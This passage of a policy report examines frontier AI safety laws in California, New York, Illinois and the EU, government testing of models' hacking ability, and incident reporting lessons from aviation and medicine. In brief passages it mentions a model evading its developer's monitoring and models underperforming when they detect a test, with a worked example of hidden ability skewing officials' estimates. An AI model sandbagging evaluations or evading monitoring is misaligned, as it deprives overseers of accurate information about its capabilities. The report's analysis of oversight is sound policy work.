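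The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any large developer, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended version is rather different and, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), closely tracks California's law in many respects.

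Illinois went further and will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| State | Start date | Main addition to California's approach | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | – | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | January 2027 | A regulator with broad powers to write further rules | Department of Financial Services |
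| Illinois | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Annual independent audits | Attorney general, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The information on Illinois penalties comes from the law firm Latham & Watkins, and the dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes the three laws as similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. New York's rule-making power could matter because, if companies publish frameworks that are too vague, the regulator may be able to ask for more detail without waiting for a new law.

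In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their safety frameworks, signatories must assess their framework at least once a year, give the EU's AI Office each update within five business days, and include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The Code thus relies more on a regulator to read the framework, while California requires developers to publish the framework itself.

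### What goes only to the regulator

California's Office of Emergency Services keeps the internal-use summaries confidential, and the law exempts the summaries, incident reports and employee reports from public records requests. The legislature reasoned that releasing such information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. For example, a description of how a model evaded its developer's monitoring might help someone repeat it.

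Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, sort the relevant information into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing each. Their list can be used for both public documents and private reports. Publication lets researchers, customers and rivals look for mistakes. A private report can include more sensitive detail, but its value depends on whether the officials who receive it have the time and skill to use it, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether they do.

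Confidential reports may also fail to reach the people who need them. SB 53 expressly lets officials pass incident and employee reports to the federal government, but its list of reports they may share doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential AI reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

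R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. SB 53 addresses this by letting a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. This is a reasonable protection for companies, but it gives readers less assurance because the company makes the redactions itself and the law provides for no routine check on them.

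### What the duties cost

Most of SB 53's duties fall on large developers because the legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. Brookings notes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. R Street expects heavy compliance burdens, but reliable cost estimates are hard to find, so most of the evidence is indirect.

Companies' behaviour suggests that the burden is tolerable. None of the affected developers objected to the basic idea of the abandoned federal reporting rule. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who suspects that a stricter law would also benefit OpenAI by hindering its competitors. That suspicion is fair, and a rich company's support is poor evidence that smaller rivals could bear the burden. But the smallest rivals fall below the $500 million threshold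 and are exempt from most of the duties.

Some people who usually dislike regulation also support the law. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises it for leaving room to experiment while giving the state timely information. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the centre-right American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that modest bills that mirror industry practice have passed in state legislatures, while the strictest ones have failed. Duties that mirror industry practice are easy to meet, but that may also limit what they reveal.

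A rough calculation shows how much the duties would have to reduce risk to justify their cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that eight companies each spend $5 million a year, or $40 million in total. If the risk proves small, most of that is wasted, and if the evidence stays unclear for ten years, the bill reaches $400 million. If the risk proves grave, the law would recover its cost by lowering the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident by 4 percentage points, or of a $100 billion disaster by 0.04 points. Published documents are unlikely to achieve the first reduction, but could plausibly achieve the second if somebody reads and acts on them.

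### What the first year revealed

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from the month before SB 53 took effect. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and the frameworks often didn't make clear who had the final decision. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores.

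The frameworks then became more detailed. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use, and Meta's gives more detail on how the company identifies risks. The laws may partly explain these changes, at least the coverage of internal use, which SB 53 requires.

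The reviewers nevertheless concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. For instance, the reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, which may make its assessment harsher, but Stelling and colleagues had found similar gaps by a different method.

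Zhu examined whether a reader can tell what a company has changed, which the other reviews mostly leave out. The study traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven developers, and compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision. Where there was an account, 64% of the material changes were "silent", meaning a reader of the account wouldn't learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Only 30% were silent under a looser test, which counts a change as disclosed if the company mentions the general type of commitment.

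Leaving aside new commitments, 75% of the changes weakened, removed or relocated a promise. Companies made 70% of the weakening changes silently, compared with 52% of the strengthening ones. Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates research, giving "2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024 as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates", though the company announced that it had sharpened its definitions. Outsiders could at least have tried to check whether research had doubled in speed, but the new wording gives them much less to check.

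SB 53 doesn't seem to have helped with this. The silent share was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five after, though eight revisions are too few to show an effect. xAI made 44 material changes between December 2025 and June 2026 and published no account of them. It is uncertain whether that breaches the duty to justify a material modification, partly because the law doesn't define "material modification".

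These figures need some caution because Zhu both designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and the other coders were AI models, which often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. But the silent share changed by only a few percentage points when two different models coded a sample.

Anthropic has published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of the seven revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that Zhu examined, but not for the largest, version 3.0. As a remedy, Zhu proposes that the law should require companies to list each material change and its direction. That would be a good low-regret measure because a company that has just rewritten its framework already knows what it altered, so listing the changes would take almost no work.

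### Disclosure written for lawyers

A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less and to word its promises loosely. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found similarly loose wording under California's separate law on training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all posted the documents that law requires, but the descriptions were too vague to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

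The first public complaint under SB 53 also concerned loose wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). The group could compare the release with the framework only because the framework was public. But Stelling and colleagues had already warned that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation, and California does not appear to have fined anyone under the law so far.

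The law's reach is also limited. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. A coalition of state attorneys general has turned to older laws instead, arguing in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes.

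Supporters of SB 53 can point out that it forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, which limits how far a company's lawyers can shield it. There is also no sign yet that the threat of fines has made companies weaken their commitments faster. In Zhu's data, 78% of changes weakened a commitment before the law took effect, and 72% did afterwards. Still, a company can usually avoid making false statements by keeping its statements vague.

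### Rewards for looking less closely

SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the risk assessments they carry out under their own frameworks, but it sets no minimum number or quality of tests. A company that runs ten demanding tests and reports an alarming result will get worse headlines than a less careful company that runs two easy tests and reports nothing alarming.

Casper and colleagues expect that a company required to document its risks can no longer protect itself by staying ignorant of them. That holds only if the law specifies what the company must look for. Outside reviewers can help by giving companies credit for the effort they put into testing. The Future of Life Institute's panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and its work with external testers, and criticised xAI for having no data on automated AI research. A reputation for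 thorough testing may help a company sell to banks or governments, though probably less than a report that finds no problems with a new model.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about problems that never appear in published documents. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" who tells the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

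The weakness is the narrow definition of a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This limits how many people can disclose confidential material, but an engineer who trains models and happens to notice something alarming may not qualify. The engineer could still report that the company had broken its framework, because the law preserves other employees' existing right to report violations. If the conduct was dangerous but legal, which is the case that worries Winter and Bullock, the engineer might have no protection.

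Written whistleblower protections may also do little in practice. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Better evidence should come from California's attorney general, who must publish an anonymised summary of employee reports every year from January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law will also protect employees who raise safety concerns and create confidential channels for them.

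### Who does the verifying?

So far, California has relied more on trusting AI companies than on verifying what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Even the public record can be hard to check. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so nobody can compare the changelog with them.

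Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a critical first step. They think California now needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. These moves give them useful knowledge of how the law works, but they also give readers a reason to compare their advice with that of outsiders.

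The Illinois audits should fill part of the gap from 2028, because auditors will be able to see whether a company followed its procedures, which the public mostly cannot. But an auditor who starts from the current framework accepts any earlier changes that weakened it, and a company can comply with a framework that requires very little. Someone outside the company has to test the model itself to find out whether it is dangerous.

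## Public capacity to evaluate AI models

Several governments now test AI models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, and the United States and the European Union have their own testing bodies. Testing can settle some disputes about what a model can do. It is less reliable for predicting what will happen when people use the model, and even a clear result is of little use if officials can neither publish it nor act on it.

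### How an evaluation team works

Evaluators start with a threat specific enough to test. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute, a public body, asked whether a model with access to a company's network could take over that network without human help. Asking whether the model could help criminals would have been too broad.

The institute then built a simulated network to attack, called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to take over fully. The institute also sets shorter puzzles in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag", but these test one skill at a time, while a real attack chains dozens of steps together.

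Testers next need to draw out the model's full ability, since a poor score may only mean that they stopped too soon. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so its score is a minimum estimate of its ability.

The institute's estimate that people would need about 20 hours to complete the attack helps put the score in context. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

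Finally, the team has to judge what the result means in practice. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but that nobody could say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Ten attempts are also a small sample, so three successes are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. But a criminal needs only one success, and if the rate is 30% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

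### How testing narrowed the dispute over Mythos

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some cybersecurity specialists thought the wider reaction was overblown. Outside testing gave them some support, suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing code to exploit them, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

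The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a weakness in software from writing an exploit for a known weakness, two abilities that had been conflated in the argument.

The answer was fairly clear for exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into an index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

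Earlier comparisons missed the difference for two reasons. Some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Many of the tests were also too easy, so both models scored near the maximum, whereas newer, harder tests showed a difference between them.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was much less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the increase may reflect how much people searched. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

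Epoch AI concluded that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Someone could test this by giving an old and a new model the same code and budget.

Policymakers could still use the review's conclusion that companies would have to repair their software much faster if models like this became widely available, whichever side is right about finding weaknesses. Epoch AI is a private organisation, but some of its most useful data came from the British institute, which had tested the April version.

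### Where testing left the argument open

Tests have done less to show where the trend is heading. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that rate. The first estimate implies growth of about 2.8 times a year, and the second about 5.9 times. The institute could not tell whether the latest results were a new trend or a single jump, which matters to a government deciding how quickly to prepare.

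The 2025 biological tests were inconclusive too. Evaluators can let a model attack a realistic network, but they have no equally direct and safe test for biological weapons.

Scores can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe how a model that tests well may still be unsafe in use, and how some models perform worse when they detect a test. A low score from such a model could mean that it lacks the ability or that it performed below its ability.

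An invented example shows how much this matters. Two officials are considering a pause that is worthwhile only if the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 30%. One puts the chance at 5% and the other at 60%. A test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Each official can update an estimate with Bayes' rule:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of this result if dangerous ÷ chance of this result if harmless)

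The table also includes a weaker version of the test, in which half of the dangerous models that would have been caught recognise the test and hide their ability.

| Dangerous models detected | Result | First official's new estimate | Second official's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Alarm | Just under 30% | 92% |
| 80% | No alarm | 1% | 25% |
| 40% | Alarm | 17% | 86% |
| 40% | No alarm | 3% | 50% |

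With the better test, both officials would reject a pause if the test raised no alarm, and they would nearly agree on one if it did. With the weaker test, they would disagree about the pause whatever the result. Evaluators who want to settle policy arguments therefore need to find out how often models hold back, which raw scores don't measure.

### The British, American and European bodies

The British institute is better funded than its American counterpart, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The American body was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

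CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired and fired one within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since then.

The bodies differ most in their legal position:

| Body | How it gets access to models | What can follow from a bad result |
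|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cooperation from developers | Publication and advice |
| US CAISSI | Voluntary agreements with developers | Advice to other parts of government, which may use powers meant for other purposes |
| European AI Office | Legal powers to demand information and access | The European Commission can order changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company |

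The European powers come from the AI Act and are scheduled to start in August 2026. A developer that wants to sell in Europe but refuses an evaluation will then risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But an office also needs the skill to examine a model, and the British institute has a longer public record of difficult tests than its European counterpart.

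The US government's access to AI models has widened even without such a law. In May, the Commerce Department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the testing focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

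The public now sees less of the centre's results. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models. In August, members of Congress began asking why, and in November the centre still wasn't publishing its research.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute inconvenient findings. Others think that being near the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and without published reports, nobody outside could detect whether findings had been altered or muted.

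A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would make the centre more secure by putting it into law and authorising funding. The House science committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a separate process focused on hacking. Several agencies were to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

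Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and the order gives the leading role to the security agencies instead of the civilian office that had done the testing.

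This design resembles a low-regret measure. A month's delay harms a developer much less than a ban would, and it lets trusted partners repair their systems before criminals have the model. But the threshold covers only hacking, and the access period is tied to a planned release, so a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use may never have to provide it.

The process became less voluntary in practice ten days after the order, when the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, imposed after the fact and without a consistent rule.

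OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, followed a similar pattern. The company limited it to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and officials had cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Critics on the right also complained of de facto licensing, including in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

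The government finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether a company that joins can still share its models with other governments. The British institute depends on companies sharing their models with it.

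There is good reason to keep some of this secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into systems would help attackers. But a classified result can persuade only people cleared to read it, so the NSA might know how dangerous a model is without that knowledge affecting the public debate. Officials could publish the threshold in general terms and whether a model crossed it, while keeping the methods of attack classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly calls for the order to rest on verifiable evidence rather than "institutional faith".

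### California's SB 813

California has chosen to encourage private testers. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

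The law does not require developers to hire any of these organisations, and the agency has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for designating them. Each organisation must report on its methods every year, but not until at least 12 months after its designation. If the agency uses all of its time, the first reports will not arrive until 2029. That is a long wait, because AI models' hacking ability may double several times a year.

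An organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, though an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the company. The state could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself, but the law lets the company choose.

A company's incentive to take part is modest. If someone sues it over harm from a model, the court can consider that an audit took place, but the audit doesn't decide the case. This limit is sensible because full protection from lawsuits would have given companies a strong reason to choose lenient auditors. Demand for audits may instead come from Illinois, which will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, although Illinois does not have to accept the auditors that California approves.

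### What testing is worth in each evidence state

If the risk proves small, a testing body can still pay for itself by showing that a precaution is unnecessary. Suppose the suspension of a popular model costs its developer and users $10 million a day, a figure invented for illustration. A team that ended one needless suspension eight days early would save them $80 million, enough to cover the British institute's yearly budget. The example is plausible because Anthropic's models were unavailable for more than two weeks in June.

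The same skills have ordinary uses too. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a US government service that grades models' performance in selected areas. Officials who buy AI software need that kind of information however safe the models are. Tests of hacking ability also address a harm that already exists, and the British institute used its Mythos results to urge organisations to install updates and control access to their systems. This part of the work is close to a no-regret measure. A team that looked only for signs of a runaway superintelligence would produce much less of value if the danger never appeared.

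If the risk is grave, testing can be worth far more than it costs, but only when a warning leads to action. The European Commission can restrict a model, while the British institute has to persuade somebody else to act. The American government acted quickly in June, but its secrecy made it hard for anyone to learn from the decision. A testing body therefore needs an agreement in advance, such as an if-then commitment, on what response an alarming result will trigger.

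If the evidence stays unclear, the cost of evaluation keeps growing because models outgrow the tests. Suppose a team builds a test eight times as demanding as anything today's models can pass. If the models' abilities double every eight months, the test stays difficult for three doublings, or two years. If they double every 4.7 months, it stays difficult for about 14 months. The British institute has been replacing its tests with harder ones since 2023 and now plans to include networks with active defenders. A government that pays for one set of tests and expects it to last a decade will soon get no useful measurements from it.

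### False reassurance, access and staff

A reassuring test result can make people less careful than they would have been without any test. In the institute's first report on Mythos Preview, the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. By June, Epoch AI had reported that the April version completed it in three of ten attempts. A power company that had become less careful after the first result would have been wrong within about two months.

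Evaluators can reduce this danger by stating what a test left out and how soon they need to repeat it. The institute did the first well when it warned that Mythos Preview had got stuck on the ordinary computer systems in the simulation, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial ones. California's agency will also have to state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Hurried readers may still remember only that a model passed, so evaluators have a reason to avoid issuing anything that looks like a safety certificate.

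Evaluators' dependence on developers is harder to deal with. American regulators can buy the cars they crash-test from dealers, but nobody can buy a model before its release. A company that grants access voluntarily can offer a weaker version or too little time, or stop cooperating after an embarrassing report. So far the leading developers have mostly cooperated, and OpenAI has asked for more money and support for the American centre. This cooperation is valuable, but a company is most likely to withdraw it when a test matters most. A legal right of access like the European one would protect against this, and would also bind developers that never volunteered.

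Governments also struggle to keep skilled evaluators because AI companies pay much more. If a specialist costs $500,000 a year including overheads, the American centre's whole budget would employ 20 people, with nothing left for computing, and the British budget would employ 160. One answer is to bring in outside help. In October, the AI company Scale published a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with the American centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Contractors can supply skills that a small agency lacks, but the agency still needs people who can judge the contractor's test.

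Publishing results is another way to make up for a small staff, because outsiders can help analyse them. Epoch AI sorted out much of the Mythos dispute without special access to the model, by combining results that the British institute, companies and academics had already released. The American centre lost staff and stopped publishing in the same year, so it gets little of this help.

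## How mandatory incident reporting works and its record in other industries

Evaluators can test a model before its release, but some problems appear only once many people use it. Under incident reporting, someone who sees a harm, or an event that could have caused one, tells an organisation that can investigate and warn others. Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have used such systems for years, with mixed results.

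### From an event to a safer practice

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Everyone on board died. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

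Incident reporting prevents an accident only if people notice the event, report it, pick the report out from less important ones, investigate the cause, share the lesson and change what they do. In 1974 the process failed at sharing the lesson.

Hospitals lose most of their warnings earlier. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the US health department's inspector general, followed a sample of harms to patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the numbers:

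- Of 266 harms, the hospitals' systems missed 49% and recorded 94. The inspectors could not classify the rest.
- The inspectors had enough information on 48 of the recorded harms. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these.
- Eleven of those investigations led to a change, such as new training.

If the 48 were typical, only 8% to 12% of the harms led to any change, depending on how many of the unclassified ones the hospitals had recorded. In nearly half of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. Hospitals still missed a smaller share of harms than the 86% HHS OIG had reported in 2012.

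Hospitals reported a larger share of harms when the law required it, but still left most of those harms unreported. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 recorded harms to an outside body, and they reported five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79.

The later steps can fail even when the data are excellent. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, found that an automated system had flagged 874 risky events around the airport in about three years (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). Reviewers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, classed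 none of them as a near collision, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule.

Controllers at the airport had proposed moving the helicopter route after a near collision in 2013. They also asked the FAA to mark dangerous "hotspots" on the pilots' chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term only for ground hazards. Helicopter operators often didn't know they had been involved in a close call. One changed its procedures as soon as it found out.

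AI has no equivalent of the safety board. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that public databases of AI incidents cover many industries and lack the specialist investigators that aviation has. A law requiring AI developers to report incidents therefore provides only part of what made aviation reporting useful.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine US industries and identified seven choices that designers have to make:

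1. the purpose of the system
2. who reports, and to whom
3. which kinds of incident it covers
4. how close an event must come to causing harm
5. whether reporting is compulsory
6. who knows the reporter's identity
7. what happens after a report

A reporting system's purpose affects most of its other design choices. A system designed for learning helps people understand a failure and avoid repeating it, while one designed for accountability makes those responsible put things right or face a penalty.

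| Choice | Usually suits learning | Usually suits accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports, and to whom | Staff and companies, to a body that cannot punish them | Companies, victims and the public, to a regulator |
| Closeness to harm | Hazards and near misses as well as harm | Serious harm |
| Compulsory? | Voluntary | Compulsory for companies |
| Identity | Confidential or anonymous | Known to the regulator, at least for companies |
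| What follows | Analysis and shared lessons | Audits, orders or fines |

One system seldom does both well, because a mechanic who could be fined for admitting a mistake has good reason to keep quiet. But a regulator can't easily follow up on a mistake if nobody knows who made it. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes. In US aviation, for example, airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA, while staff can report near misses confidentially to NASA.

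Near misses are valuable mainly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A duty to report only disasters therefore excludes most of the available warnings.

The kind of incident affects how widely a report should circulate. Telling other companies about a safety hazard helps them avoid it, but publishing a security flaw may help attackers. Violations of people's rights, such as discrimination by a machine, are a third kind of incident, and few existing reporting systems handle both rights and safety.

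Reports also have to come from people who know what happened. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Someone harmed by a chatbot may likewise complain to the company that runs it rather than to the developer of the underlying model, so a reporting duty on developers alone could miss the complaint.

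Vague definitions of a reportable incident let companies avoid reporting. When the US road safety agency's requirements were unclear, carmakers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled its cars for the problem the agency had identified. A definition that is too broad produces more reports than anyone can read.

Speed and completeness also conflict. Wei and Heim suggest a short notice soon after a serious incident, with details to follow. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) similarly proposes that facts that are hard to establish at first, such as how many users were harmed, could be optional or reported later.

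### Aviation's confidential reports

After the TWA crash, the FAA agreed to pay for a national reporting system but asked NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA expected its power to punish people would discourage them from reporting. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Reporting is voluntary, and NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use a report to take action against the person who sent it, a kind of protection lawyers call a safe harbour.

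Pilots and other aviation workers have sent NASA more than 2.3 million reports, and now usually send over 10,000 a month. NASA has used these reports to issue more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, about one for every 280 reports. The reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans distracting activity during critical parts of a flight.

This is strong evidence that people will report their own mistakes if they feel safe doing so. The evidence that ASRS has prevented crashes is weaker. NASA itself writes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved.

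Voluntary reports are also incomplete. Before the 2025 collision, one programme for airline pilots received about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters near Reagan National. Radar data showed that helicopters on two nearby routes came within 500 feet of a plane using the airport about 67 times a year. The safety board wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them, so that detection no longer depends on someone deciding to file a report.

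Other industries have found ASRS hard to copy. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and their workers have almost no unions. Unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

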